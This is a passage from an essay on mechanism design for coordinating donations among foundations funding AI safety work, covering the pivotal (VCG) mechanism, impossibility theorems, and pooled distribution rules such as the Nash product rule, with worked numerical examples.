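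The bigger problem is that the value a donor reports determines what she pays. Samuelson warned in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). Suppose C says that the suite is worth $0.3 million to her instead of $0.8 million. The stated values now total $3.1 million, which still covers the cost, and C's share falls to $0.29 million. She saves about $0.38 million, of which A pays $0.24 million and B pays the rest.

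B can do the same. If B alone halves her report, the total is $3.1 million, and if C alone halves hers, it is $3.2 million, so the suite is still funded in either case. If both halve their reports, the total is $2.7 million and nobody gets the suite. This is the game of chicken again, since each wants to understate while the other tells the truth.

When the budget can vary, the donors may gain nothing from the rule. Suppose each donor reports a number r, claiming that a budget of G is worth r ln G to her. The rule then sets the budget equal to the sum of the reports and charges each donor her own r. Raising her report by a dollar therefore costs a donor a dollar and adds a dollar to the budget, just as giving a dollar would. A reports 1.8, B and C report zero, and the budget is $1.8 million, as it was without the rule.

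### The pivotal mechanism

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists before 1970 generally believed that this problem had no solution. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then independently found solutions, unaware that William Vickrey's 1961 paper on auctions already contained the basic idea. The family of rules that grew out of their work is called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG. Clarke published first, in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971), but few economists noticed. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, blamed this partly on how counterintuitive the idea was and partly on Clarke's difficult writing.

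In Clarke's version, the pivotal mechanism, a donor's share of the cost doesn't depend on the value she states. Before anyone reports a value, the donors agree on how to split the cost of the suite, say $1.0 million each. Each donor then states her value, and her net value is that amount minus her share. If all three are honest, the net values are $0.8 million for A, zero for B and −$0.2 million for C. The sum is $0.6 million, which is positive, so the suite goes ahead.

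The last step is to work out what would have happened without each donor's report. Without A's, the net values of B and C add up to −$0.2 million, so the suite would not have gone ahead. A is therefore pivotal, meaning that her report changed the decision, and she pays $0.2 million on top of her cost share, equal to the combined net loss that B and C reported. Without B's report the sum is $0.6 million, and without C's it is $0.8 million. The suite would have gone ahead in either case, so B and C pay only their cost shares.

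To prove that reporting honestly is a donor's best strategy, let v be the donor's true net value and S the sum of the net values that the others report.

- If S is positive, the suite goes ahead without her. She can accept this and get v, or block the suite and pay S, which leaves her with −S.
- If S is zero or negative, the suite fails without her. She can accept this and get nothing, or push the suite through and pay −S, which leaves her with v + S.

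In both cases she prefers the suite exactly when v + S is positive. The rule funds the suite exactly when her reported net value plus S is positive, so reporting v always gets her the outcome she prefers. She also can't lower her charge for that outcome, because the charge depends only on what the others report.

In the example, A would pay the same $0.2 million whether she claimed the suite was worth $1.3 million or $10 million. If she claimed $1.2 million or less, she would avoid the charge but lose the suite and a gain of $0.6 million. C could block the suite by claiming it was worth $0.2 million or less, but she would pay $0.8 million to avoid a loss of $0.2 million.

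### What the donors pay for honesty

The cost shares already cover the suite, so A's extra $0.2 million doesn't go towards it. Tideman and Tullock insist that the money must be wasted or go to people outside the group. If the donors split it equally among themselves instead, C can cut her report to $0.3 million, which raises A's extra charge to $0.7 million without stopping the suite. C's share of the refund then grows from $0.07 million to $0.23 million. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give a two-person example in which, for the same reason, somebody who wants the project pretends to oppose it.

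So the mechanism produces the right decision about the suite, but the allocation is inefficient, because returning A's $0.2 million would make her better off and nobody worse off. How much this matters depends mostly on the number of participants. Clarke estimated that with more than ten participants, and shares that were off by an average of 10%, the excess would be at most 0.05% of the cost. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if Americans voted on the annual federal budget this way, the charges would total about $2,000 for the whole country. The charges are more significant with three donors. If they use the mechanism to choose the size of the budget in the logarithmic example, with equal cost shares, A is charged about $82,000, B $8,000 and C $32,000, which together is 3.4% of the $3.6 million budget.

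C objects instead that equal shares leave her worse off than staying out. Shares of $1.6 million, $0.8 million and $0.6 million would have prevented this, because all three donors would benefit. None of them would be pivotal, so nobody would pay a charge. But the donors have to choose the shares without using the reports. Tideman and Tullock suggest hiring somebody to guess the shares and docking his pay by some multiple of the resulting charges. He must not base his guesses on a person's earlier reports, or people would misreport now to get a smaller share in later rounds. Foundations that met every year would find this rule hard to follow, since past reports would be the best evidence anyone had.

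A donor can also owe money for a project that never happens. If the suite were worth only $0.1 million to C, the three values would add up to $2.9 million and the suite would rightly go unfunded. C's report would be pivotal in stopping it, so she would pay $0.8 million. Osborne and Rubinstein expect people to find such bills unacceptable. They add that the mechanism isn't very transparent and that people need time or experience to see why honest reporting is in their interest, which is one reason economists have tested such mechanisms in the laboratory.

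The proof of truthfulness covers only a donor acting alone. B can spare A her charge by exaggerating, even if A reports truthfully. If B claims that the suite is worth $1.3 million, the net values of B and C add up to $0.1 million, so A is no longer pivotal. B pays the same as before, and A can reward B later with a grant to something B likes.

Clarke thought that side deals like this would not distort the decision and would rarely be worth the trouble. He is right about the decision here, because A and B only save money that would otherwise be wasted. But suppose the suite is worth nothing to C, so that the total value is $2.8 million and the donors should not buy it. If A and B each claim $3.0 million, the suite goes ahead and neither is pivotal, because the other's claim outweighs C's objection. A gains $0.8 million, B breaks even, and C pays $1.0 million for something she doesn't want.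 Tideman and Tullock acknowledged that coalitions could exploit the process, and calculated that each member's benefit grows with the square of the number of other members. They still suspected that the process was harder to exploit than most voting methods. Collusion seems a serious risk among a few foundations whose staff talk regularly.

### Why a cleverer charge doesn't help

There is little room for a formula that keeps the honesty and avoids the waste. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) assumes that donors can have any values and that their preferences are quasi-linear, which means that a donor's gain is her value for the project minus what she pays. It shows that every truthful mechanism that always makes the decision with the highest total value then belongs to the class that Groves proposed. In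 a Groves mechanism, each donor receives S, the sum of the others' reported net values, whenever the project goes ahead, plus or minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. In the pivotal mechanism, the amount subtracted is S when S is positive and zero otherwise.

Holmstrom (1979) proved that the Groves formula is still the only option after implausible values are ruled out, as long as the remaining values form a convex set, such as every value between zero and $5 million.

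No Groves mechanism can balance the budget for every set of reports, as an example with two donors shows. Suppose each donor's net value is either +1 or −1, after cost shares that cover the project. Add the total payments to the donors when both report +1 to the total when both report −1, then subtract the totals in the two mixed cases. The amounts that depend only on the other donor's report cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This leaves the payments that give each donor the other's reported net value if the project goes ahead. They total 2 when both report +1 and zero in the other three cases, so the result is 2. If the budget balanced in all four cases, the result would be zero.

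Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, found that in a broad class of problems, including some with public goods, any mechanism that nobody can manipulate misses the efficient outcome in almost every case. Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended the result to continuous mechanisms in any economy whose members cannot be split into groups with no potential conflicts of interest between them.

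Adding voluntary participation makes the problem worse. Suppose a mechanism is truthful, always makes the right decision about the suite, and never leaves a donor worse off. B and C report a total of $1.8 million, so the suite goes ahead whenever A reports more than $1.2 million. A must pay the same amount for every such report, or she would choose the one with the lowest payment. She also can't pay more than $1.2 million, because if she valued the suite at just over $1.2 million, she would lose by taking part. By the same argument, B pays at most $0.4 million and C at most $0.2 million. The donors therefore pay at most $1.8 million for a suite that costs $3.0 million.

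| Donor | Value | Proportional charge | Pivotal, equal shares | Truthful and voluntary (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.8m | $1.50m | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| B | $1.0m | $0.83m | $1.0m | $0.4m |
| C | $0.8m | $0.67m | $1.0m | $0.2m |
| Total | $3.6m | $3.0m | $3.2m | $1.8m |

A mechanism for sharing the cost of a public good therefore can't be truthful, efficient, budget-balanced and voluntary for all the values that donors might have. If everyone already knew that the suite was worth far more than its cost to each donor, nobody would need to ask donors for their values. *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget* (Kuzmics and Steg, 2016) summarises earlier work showing that efficiency, budget balance and voluntary participation still conflict when honesty only has to be best for each donor on average, and donors' values are independent draws from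 a distribution that everybody knows. A version of the pivotal mechanism has the smallest expected deficit, but that expected deficit is typically above zero.

An outside sponsor could cover the missing $1.2 million, but the sponsor's bill rises as the donors value the suite more. If the suite were worth $2.0 million to each donor, any two together would value it at more than its $3.0 million cost, so none would be pivotal. All three would pay nothing, and the sponsor would owe the full $3.0 million.

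Large groups do even worse if everyone has to agree. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when participation is voluntary and decisions must be unanimous, the probability of funding a public project tends to zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project could make them all better off. The Academy suggests this may help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French ones, which required unanimity.

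### Giving something up

Kuzmics and Steg studied mechanisms that must be truthful, voluntary and exactly balanced, but need not be efficient. The best such mechanism sets a price for each donor before anyone reports. If every donor's value exceeds her price, they all pay and the project goes ahead. Any donor whose value is below her price can veto it. Prices of $1.6 million, $0.8 million and $0.6 million would work for the suite. With equal prices of $1.0 million, C would veto it. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023) similarly find that, among truthful, feasible and voluntary mechanisms that no other such mechanism improves on, only unanimity treats all participants alike.

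For projects of variable size, Kuzmics and Steg describe a counterpart due to Shigehiro Serizawa. The donors split the cost equally, each says how large a budget she would want given that split, and they fund the smallest budget named. In the logarithmic example, A would ask for $5.4 million, B for $3.0 million and C for $2.4 million, so each pays $0.8 million towards a budget of $2.4 million. That achieves a little over three-fifths of the possible improvement over A paying alone. C has no reason to lie, because $2.4 million is the budget she wants when she pays a third of the cost. A foundation could explain the rule to its board in two sentences. However, C would still prefer to stay out if she were sure that A would then spend $1.8 million without her.

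Groves and John Ledyard instead gave up truthfulness. In their 1977 mechanism the donors' reports only have to be in Nash equilibrium, which means that each donor's report is the best reply to the others'. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, call this a considerably weaker standard. Each donor proposes an amount to add to the budget, and the group buys the sum of the proposals. In one version for three donors, in millions of dollars, A pays

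G/3 + (1/3)(a − (b + c)/2)² − (1/4)(b − c)²,

where a, b and c are the proposals and G is their sum. A pays a third of the cost and a penalty for departing from the average of the other two proposals, and gets a rebate that depends on how far those two differ. B and C pay by the same formula with the letters exchanged. The payments always add up to G.

With the logarithmic values, A, B and C propose about $1.37 million, $1.14 million and $1.09 million in equilibrium, which sum to the efficient $3.6 million. The penalties make A want to add less and B and C want to add more, until the last dollar is worth to each donor exactly what it costs them. But A pays $1.22 million, B $1.18 million and C $1.20 million, even though A values the work more than twice as much as C does. B and C would be far better off letting A pay alone, so this mechanism works only if they can't leave. The donors also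 have to find the equilibrium, and A can't work out her best proposal from her own values alone, because it depends on what B and C propose.

The expected-externality mechanism, which Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979, relies on shared beliefs. Each donor receives the net value that the others can expect given her report, instead of the net value that they actually state. Since no donor can change the amount another receives, the others can pay that amount without distorting anyone's incentives.

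Suppose two donors agree to split the cost of a tool equally. After paying her share, each has a net value of either $300,000 or −$100,000, with equal probability. They buy the tool unless both report the negative value. If a donor reports the high value, they always buy the tool, and the other donor's expected net value is $100,000. If she reports the low value, they buy it only when the other's value is high, so the other's expected net value is $150,000. Each donor receives the amount set by her own report and pays the amount set by the other's. If their reports differ, the donor who reported the high value therefore pays the other $50,000. If their reports match, no money changes hands. The budget always balances, and each donor does best on average by reporting honestly if the other does too.

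A donor who knows that her value is low expects to lose $25,000 by taking part, even after the compensation. Before she knew her value, she expected to gain $125,000, so she might have signed a binding agreement then. Foundations could perhaps commit to a year of such decisions before seeing the proposals. They would also have to agree on the probabilities, and a donor who thinks these are wrong may no longer expect to do best by stating her true value.

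### Do donors fit the model?

These mechanisms assume that a dollar is worth the same to a donor however much she has already paid, which economists call quasi-linearity. This is roughly true of Coefficient Giving, since spending another $1 million hardly changes the value of the worst grant it funds. But a donor with $2 million a year would have to cancel better and better grants as she paid more. She might even value the suite at more than she could pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that truthful mechanisms can achieve little without quasi-linearity.

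Adding up dollars also gives the most influence to donors with the most money. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, two rich people would each pay 100 for a project that benefits them slightly, while 99 poor people whom it hurts badly could each pay only 1 to stop it. The project goes ahead, and the rich pay nothing extra under the pivotal mechanism. Individual donors may object to a rule that gives more weight to a large foundation's mild interest than to their own firm convictions.

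The mechanisms also assume that each donor knows her own value and wouldn't revise it after hearing the others' reports. But a donor's stated value depends partly on her beliefs about the evidence and about how much more money the project can use. If A reports a high value because she knows something about a developer's plans, C ought to raise her own value when she hears A's report. The proof that honesty is best leaves out this effect, because it assumes that the others' reports change only C's bill.

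The most important difference is that donors care about what other donors do with their money. Peters (2017), in *Economic Design for Effective Altruism*, observes that a donor typically cares about the good done by all donations together, not only by her own. He considers VCG mechanisms a natural starting point for coordinating donations but thinks that burning money "seems unacceptable" in this setting. Sending the money to another charity may not solve the problem. If C values that charity's work, C has a reason to push up A's charge, and if A values it, A loses little by paying the charge.

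Donors who care about each other's grants may misstate their values under the pivotal mechanism even if nobody colludes. When A avoids her $0.2 million charge, she can spend the money on biosecurity research. If B values each dollar of that spending at 10 cents, B can gain $20,000 by exaggerating the value of the suite. If C thinks that A's other grants do harm, C will understate the suite's value to increase A's charge. The mechanism gives people reason to report their true values if they care only about the project and their own money, but most of the donors who might use it also care about other things.

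## Pooling donations under a distribution rule

The mechanisms in the last section determine how much each donor should pay. Often a foundation's board has already settled that by approving a budget for AI safety, and the staff only choose the grants. Such donors can pool their budgets and let a distribution rule divide the total among projects according to the donors' reported preferences. No donor pays more than she contributed and every dollar goes to some project, so the budget always balances.

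Suppose two donors have $3 million each. One accepts evaluations and biosecurity research, the other accepts evaluations and lawsuits over biased lending, and neither minds which of her two projects gets the money. If each splits her money equally between her two projects, evaluations get $3 million and the other two projects get $1.5 million each, so each donor sees $4.5 million go to projects she accepts. If they pool their money and give it all to evaluations, each sees $6 million go to a project she accepts.

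Schemes that let each giver name only one organisation miss this gain. Italian taxpayers, for example, can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a single organisation, and in 2017 more than 10 million of them directed over 300 million euros. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) argues that if taxpayers listed every organisation they would be happy to support, the state could probably find a division of the money that all of them preferred. The paper also mentions that Open Philanthropy had asked academics for ways to coordinate giving by different foundations.

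In the model, each donor commits a sum and states how much a dollar to each project is worth to her. A project is acceptable to her if that value is above zero. Her utility is the money each project receives times her value for a dollar there, summed over all projects. In the simplest version, every acceptable project has a value of 1, so her utility is the money that goes to projects she accepts. A project's tenth million dollars is worth as much to her as its first, unlike in the logarithmic example.

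Brandl and colleagues want a rule to be efficient and to reward contributions, meaning that an extra dollar from a donor must add at least a dollar to the total for projects she accepts. If it adds less, she does better to give the dollar to those projects directly.

### Four ways to divide $5 million

*Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl et al., 2021) compares several rules on an example with five donors and four projects. Suppose each donor gives $1 million. Donor 1 accepts evaluations and interpretability, donor 2 evaluations and biosecurity, donor 3 legal work and interpretability, donor 4 legal work and biosecurity, and donor 5 only evaluations. The last column of the table shows how much money, in millions of dollars, goes to projects each donor accepts. The first row, an equal split, shows what might happen if the donors acted separately.

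| Rule | Evaluations | Legal work | Interpretability | Biosecurity | Donors 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $2.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 |
| Utilitarian | $5.0m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5, 5, 0, 0, 5 |
| Conditional utilitarian | $3.0m | $1.0m | $0.5m | $0.5m | 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3 |
| Nash product | $3.0m | $2.0m | 0 | 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 3 |

Under the equal split, each donor's money goes only to projects on her own list, so contributing is safe. But the split is inefficient, because the Nash product rule gives donor 5 another $1 million of evaluations and leaves the other four donors just as well off.

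The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the donors' utilities, which here means giving everything to the project that most donors accept. It is efficient, and it is truthful when donors only state which projects they accept, since leaving an acceptable project off the list can only lower that project's chances. But donors 3 and 4 pay $2 million and get nothing, so they would leave. The VCG mechanisms from the last section pick the same outcome as the utilitarian rule, which is one reason Brandl and colleagues consider them unsuitable for this problem.

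The conditional utilitarian rule sends each donor's money to whichever project on her own list has the most support, and splits it if there is a tie. Donors 1, 2 and 5 fund evaluations, and donors 3 and 4 each split their money between two projects with two supporters each. This rule is truthful and rewards contributions, but it isn't quite efficient. Moving interpretability's $0.5 million to evaluations and biosecurity's $0.5 million to legal work would benefit donor 5 and harm nobody. But evaluations would then get $3.5 million, and the donors who accept them put in only $3.0 million, so donor 3 or donor 4 would have to pay for a project she doesn't accept.

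### The Nash product rule

The Nash product rule extends the two-donor bargaining solution to any number of donors, with each donor weighted by her contribution. If donor i contributes Cᵢ and gets utility uᵢ, the rule chooses the division of the pool that maximises

u₁^C₁ × u₂^C₂ × … × uₙ^Cₙ,

or, equivalently, C₁ ln u₁ + C₂ ln u₂ + … + Cₙ ln uₙ. A division that leaves one contributor with nothing makes the product zero, so the rule never chooses it. A donor who gives $2 million has the same influence as two donors with her preferences who give $1 million each.

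Take four new donors, W, X, Y and Z, who give $1 million each. W accepts evaluations and interpretability, X only evaluations, Y interpretability and legal work, and Z only legal work. If E, I and L are the budgets of the three projects, the rule maximises

(E + I) × E × (I + L) × L, where E + I + L = 4.

The rule allocates $2 million to evaluations, nothing to interpretability and $2 million to legal work. For each donor, $2 million goes to projects she accepts, so the product is 16. An equal split would give the projects $1.5 million, $1.0 million and $1.5 million, for a product of about 14.

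The rule rewards contributions. Without X, the pool falls to $3 million, and the rule gives interpretability and legal work $1.5 million each and evaluations nothing. When X contributes $1 million, evaluations receive $2 million, because the rule now sends W's money there too. Brandl and colleagues prove that a contribution always increases the total for projects the donor accepts by at least the amount contributed. They know of no other rule that guarantees this and is also efficient for any number of projects.

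The rule is also decomposable, meaning its result can be split into separate gifts so that each donor pays only for projects she accepts. With all four donors in the pool, W and X pay for evaluations, and Y and Z pay for legal work. This matters if the donors keep control of their money and only want advice on where to send it, since a foundation's trustees would ignore advice to fund something they reject.

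The proof is short. At the maximum, moving a little money between two funded projects can't increase the product. This implies that for every funded project x,

C₁u₁(x)/u₁ + C₂u₂(x)/u₂ + … + Cₙuₙ(x)/uₙ = 1,

where uᵢ(x) is the value to donor i of a dollar to x. Multiplying both sides by x's budget turns the right-hand side into that budget and splits the left-hand side into one amount per donor. Each amount is zero if the donor doesn't accept x, and a donor's amounts across all projects add up to her contribution. These amounts are the gifts.

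The rule divides each donor's money among projects in proportion to the utility she gets from each. Suppose one donor accepts only evaluations, while another values a dollar to legal work three times as much as a dollar to evaluations, and each gives $1 million. The rule gives evaluations $1.5 million and legal work $0.5 million. The second donor gets half of her utility from each project, so half of her money goes to each. The utilitarian rule would put all $2 million into legal work, even though the first donor doesn't accept legal work.

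Donors can find the result without a central office. They start from any division that gives every project something. Each donor then divides her own contribution among the projects in proportion to the utility she got from each, and the donors repeat this step with the new totals. Suppose W, X, Y and Z start with equal budgets for the three projects. W initially gets as much utility from evaluations as from interpretability, so she gives each $0.5 million. Y splits her money in the same way, which leaves interpretability with $1.0 million and the other two projects with $1.5 million each. W now gets 60% of her utility from evaluations, so she gives them $0.6 million. Interpretability falls to $0.8 million, and the other two projects rise to $1.6 million each. Interpretability gets $0.67 million in the next round and $0.57 million in the one after.

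Thomas Cover proved in 1984, in work on choosing stocks, that this procedure approaches the maximum. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, who wrote *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (2023), describe it as quite fast in practice in slides from a later talk. It is slow here because interpretability only just misses out on funding. After ten rounds, interpretability still has $0.31 million. But every round after the start gives each donor a set of gifts that she accepts, so the donors can stop after any of these rounds.

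### Giving outside the pool

The guarantee about contributions treats all acceptable projects alike, but most donors have favourites. Suppose three donors have $1 million each, and each values a dollar to a shared project 60% as much as a dollar to her own favourite, which the other two consider worthless. The Nash product rule puts all $3 million into the shared project, which each donor values as much as $1.8 million to her favourite. If one donor stays out, the rule still puts the other two donors' $2 million into the shared project. She gets $1.2 million of value from that without contributing, plus $1 million from funding her favourite herself, for a total of $2.2 million. She is therefore better off staying out, so the free-riding problem described in earlier sections arises here too.

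The same example shows that no efficient rule avoids this for every group of donors. An efficient rule never funds two favourites at once, because moving a dollar from each of them to the shared project would benefit all three donors. So when all three take part, at least two favourites get nothing, and we can call one of the donors who favour those the third donor. When only the first two take part, at least one of their favourites also gets nothing. The donor who favours it could have got $1.0 million of value alone, so the shared project must get at least $1.67 million to keep her in. The third donor gets $1.0 million of value from that funding without joining, and could get another $1.0 million by funding her own favourite. The rule must therefore give her at least $2.0 million of value to attract her, which would take $3.33 million for the shared project out of a pool of $3 million.

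The conditional utilitarian rule has the same weakness. A donor with a strong favourite can list only that project, let the others fund the shared project, and end up with $2.2 million of value instead of $1.8 million. The rule removes the incentive to misreport only for donors who value every project they accept equally.

Even after a donor joins, her money may pay for something else if the pool also contains money that somebody controls freely. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026) models donors with different purposes who give to a government's budget, each towards a particular service. If a service would get more than its guaranteed minimum anyway, a gift to it gives the government more to spend on the categories it adjusts freely. If the minimum binds, the gift raises the minimum. A guarantee of at least $1 million for evaluations therefore gives a donor little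 protection from displacement if the fund's managers already planned to spend $2 million on them.

### Hiding a project from the rule

Under the Nash product rule, a donor can gain by pretending not to want a project that others will pay for. Suppose W reports that she accepts only interpretability. The rule now maximises

I × E × (I + L) × L,

and the answer is $1.0 million for evaluations and $1.5 million each for interpretability and legal work. W really accepts evaluations as well as interpretability, so $2.5 million goes to projects she accepts, up from $2.0 million. Evaluations lose half their money.

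| Budget or donor | Truthful reports | W hides evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | $2.0m | $1.0m |
| Interpretability | 0 | $1.5m |
| Legal work | $2.0m | $1.5m |
| W's acceptable projects | $2.0m | $2.5m |
| X's acceptable projects | $2.0m | $1.0m |
| Y's acceptable projects | $2.0m | $3.0m |
| Z's acceptable projects | $2.0m | $1.5m |

The lie works because the product is low whenever any donor's utility is low. W seems to have no source of utility except interpretability, so the rule funds it, while X's money keeps going to evaluations. Y can do the same by leaving legal work off its list. If both W and Y list only interpretability, it gets $2 million and the other two projects get $1 million each. W and Y then each have $3 million going to projects they accept, while X and Z each have only the $1 million they contributed.

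To gain by lying, W needs some idea of what the others will report. In the opening example with two donors, hiding evaluations could backfire. The liar's $3 million would go to biosecurity research, but the other donor's money might go to lawsuits, leaving $3 million on projects she accepts instead of $6 million. But a few large funders who read one another's grant announcements can guess fairly well who will pay for what.

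### What no rule can do

Brandl and colleagues set misreporting aside because a better formula would not prevent it. They cite Aanund Hylland's 1980 proof that if donors can put any values on projects, every efficient rule is open to misreporting except a dictatorship, which always follows one donor's wishes.

When donors report only which projects they accept, the utilitarian rule is both efficient and truthful, but it may spend nothing on the projects a donor accepts. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005), in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, showed that an efficient and truthful rule cannot also guarantee each of n donors that at least 1/n of the money goes to projects she accepts. Their proof needed at least five donors and 17 projects, and assumed that the rule treats all donors alike and all projects alike. They conjectured that an efficient and truthful rule could not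 even guarantee that some money goes to projects each donor accepts.

Brandt, Brandl and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2021. With at least six donors and four projects, no rule can be efficient and truthful while always giving some money to at least one project acceptable to each donor. They used a computer program that solves logical puzzles to find the proof, which works through 386 sets of reports. If the rule must treat donors alike and projects alike, five donors are enough for the impossibility to hold, and the proof fits in a paragraph.

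That argument, from the 2023 slides, uses the five donors in the first table. Suppose that donor 4 really accepts evaluations and legal work, and the other donors are unchanged. If legal work and interpretability swapped names, the same five lists would appear, held by different donors. A rule that treats donors and projects alike must therefore give the two projects equal amounts. These can't be zero, because donor 3 accepts nothing else, so some money goes to interpretability, which donor 4 doesn't accept. Now suppose donor 4 claims to accept legal work and biosecurity, as in the table. Interpretability and biosecurity are now interchangeable, so they get equal amounts. These must be zero, because moving any money from them to evaluations and legal work would help donor 5 and hurt nobody. All $5 million therefore goes to evaluations and legal work, both of which donor 4 really accepts.

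Under the Nash product rule, this lie raises the funding for projects donor 4 finds acceptable from about $4.35 million to $5 million. The theorem holds for every other rule too, so a designer who insists on efficiency has to accept that some donors will have reason to lie or that some contributors will be unhappy.

Some weaker forms of truthfulness are possible. One rule, called leximin, maximises the utility of the worst-off donor, then the next worst-off, and so on. Donors have no reason to lie under this rule if they can't benefit from projects they claimed not to want. A gym can enforce this condition by checking membership cards, but evaluations benefit W whether or not she says she wants them.

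Under the Nash product rule, a project can lose money when another donor starts to accept it, although the known losses are small. In one example with nine donors, the project's share falls from two-thirds to 65.8%. Brandl and colleagues describe an efficient and decomposable alternative, the sequential utilitarian rule, that avoids this. It first assigns the money of donors who accept the most popular projects, then gradually gives more weight to the remaining donors until another project becomes the most popular. But under this rule, a donor can be worse off joining than staying away. The smallest example they know of has 45 donors. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues have since proposed a family of simple rules intended to be approximately fair. Each voter controls part of the budget and repeatedly spends it on candidates she approves.

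For a few foundations whose staff know each other's preferences, the conditional utilitarian rule seems the better choice if they are indifferent among the projects on their lists. In the five-donor example, it wastes an opportunity worth $0.5 million to one donor, but nobody has to wonder whether the other lists are honest. A foundation could also explain it to its board more easily than a rule based on a product of utilities.

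### Projects that need each other

So far, donors have treated a dollar to one acceptable project as a substitute for a dollar to another. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies donors who want projects funded in fixed proportions, known as Leontief preferences. Such a donor's utility is the smallest ratio of budget to weight among the projects she wants, where the weights are the proportions she wants. If she gives two projects a weight of 1 each and they get $4 million and $6 million, her utility is 4 (in millions), and the extra $2 million for the second project doesn't increase it.

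Suppose one donor wants interpretability and evaluations in equal amounts, another wants evaluations and legal work in equal amounts, and each has $6 million. If each splits her own money in half, evaluations get $6 million and the other two projects get $3 million each, so both donors have a utility of 3. The equilibrium distribution rule divides the money so that neither donor would want to move any of her own contribution. Here, each project gets $4 million. The first donor gives $4 million to interpretability and $2 million to evaluations, the second gives $4 million to legal work and $2 million to evaluations, and both have a utility of 4.

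The shared project got too much when the donors in this example gave separately, because each paid for half of her plan without allowing for the other's gift. The effect grows with the number of donors. In one of Brandt and colleagues' examples, ten donors have $30 each. Each wants a charity for a common disease to get twice as much as a charity for a rare disease, and each has a different rare disease in mind. If they give separately, the common-disease charity gets $200 and each rare-disease charity gets $10. Under the equilibrium rule, they get $50 and $25, the ratio all ten donors wanted.

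Under this rule, a donor doesn't gain by hiding her interest in the shared project. If the first donor claims to want only interpretability, her whole $6 million goes there, and the other donor splits her money between evaluations and legal work. Evaluations get $3 million, and the first donor's true utility falls from 4 to 3. Brandt and colleagues prove that the rule is truthful, even against groups of donors who coordinate their lies. It is also efficient, gives the same result as the Nash product rule for these preferences, and makes a donor strictly better off when she contributes more.

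Donors can reach the equilibrium by taking turns, provided they can see where the others' money went. On her turn, each donor directs her budget wherever it best serves the proportions she prefers. If they repeat this, say every month, the average division approaches the equilibrium, and it keeps adjusting if preferences occasionally change.

A donor can still gain by giving outside the pool. Suppose the first donor stays out until the rule has divided the second donor's $6 million equally between evaluations and legal work. She then puts $4.5 million into interpretability and $1.5 million into evaluations. Both of her projects now have $4.5 million, compared with $4 million each if she had joined. The second donor's utility drops from 4 to 3. The theorem about truthfulness covers donors who contribute less to the pool, but not donors who then spend the difference on projects the pool has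 left short of money.

The result also depends on donors wanting strict proportions between budgets. Suppose each donor's utility is instead the product of the two budgets she cares about, so a larger budget for one project can partly make up for a smaller budget for the other. At $4 million per project, her utility is 16. If the first donor lies as before, her projects get $6 million and $3 million, raising her utility to 18. The equal split is also inefficient, because spending $6 million on evaluations and $3 million on each of the other projects would give both donors a utility of 18.

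So the right budget for the shared project depends on how well the projects can replace each other. If they are perfect substitutes, it is efficient to put all $12 million into evaluations. The efficient amount is $6 million with the product and $4 million with fixed proportions.

Fixed proportions describe some safety work well. Outside testers can do little with a test suite if no developer gives them access to a model, and a team without engineers can't use a computing budget. But these inputs are usually parts of one project, which a single grant can cover. Fixed proportions are less plausible across a whole portfolio, since they imply that a donor who wants evaluations and interpretability sees no value in good evaluations if interpretability gets nothing. Two teams that build similar tools are close to substitutes. Most pairs of grants probably lie between these extremes, where neither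 the truthfulness theorem nor the advice to concentrate everything on the shared project fully applies.

### Harmful projects, minimum budgets and new evidence

All these models assume that a project is worth at least zero to every donor, so a donor who thinks a project is dangerous submits the same report as one who thinks it is useless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets people publicly disendorse a grant, but these rules don't use such objections. The Nash product rule also can't simply take negative values as input, because the product of two negative utilities is positive.

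Decomposability protects a donor from paying for a project she considers harmful, but her contribution can still increase that project's budget. Suppose that X, who accepts only evaluations, believes that lawsuits do harm by making laboratories more secretive. Without her, legal work gets $1.5 million. When she adds her $1 million, W's money moves from interpretability to evaluations, Y's money moves in response from interpretability to legal work, and legal work ends up with $2 million. The rule's guarantee to X still holds, since her $1 million added $2 million to evaluations. But she may well think that the extra $0.5 million of lawsuits does more harm than the extra evaluations do good.

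Donors who directly oppose each other could gain from cancelling their gifts, as in moral trade. Peters mentions a mechanism for this by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It might work better than pairing such donors off, but it requires the organiser to add money.

Projects also have minimum budgets. Suppose each of the three projects in the W, X, Y and Z example needs at least $2 million to hire a team. If all four donors report truthfully, two projects can hire teams. If W hides her interest in evaluations, the budgets become $1.0 million, $1.5 million and $1.5 million, and no project can hire a team. Hiding her interest would benefit W if there were no minimum, but here it leaves all four donors worse off. Models of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on part of a city's spending, usually give projects fixed costs. But in most of these models the city already owns the money,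 so nobody needs a reason to contribute.

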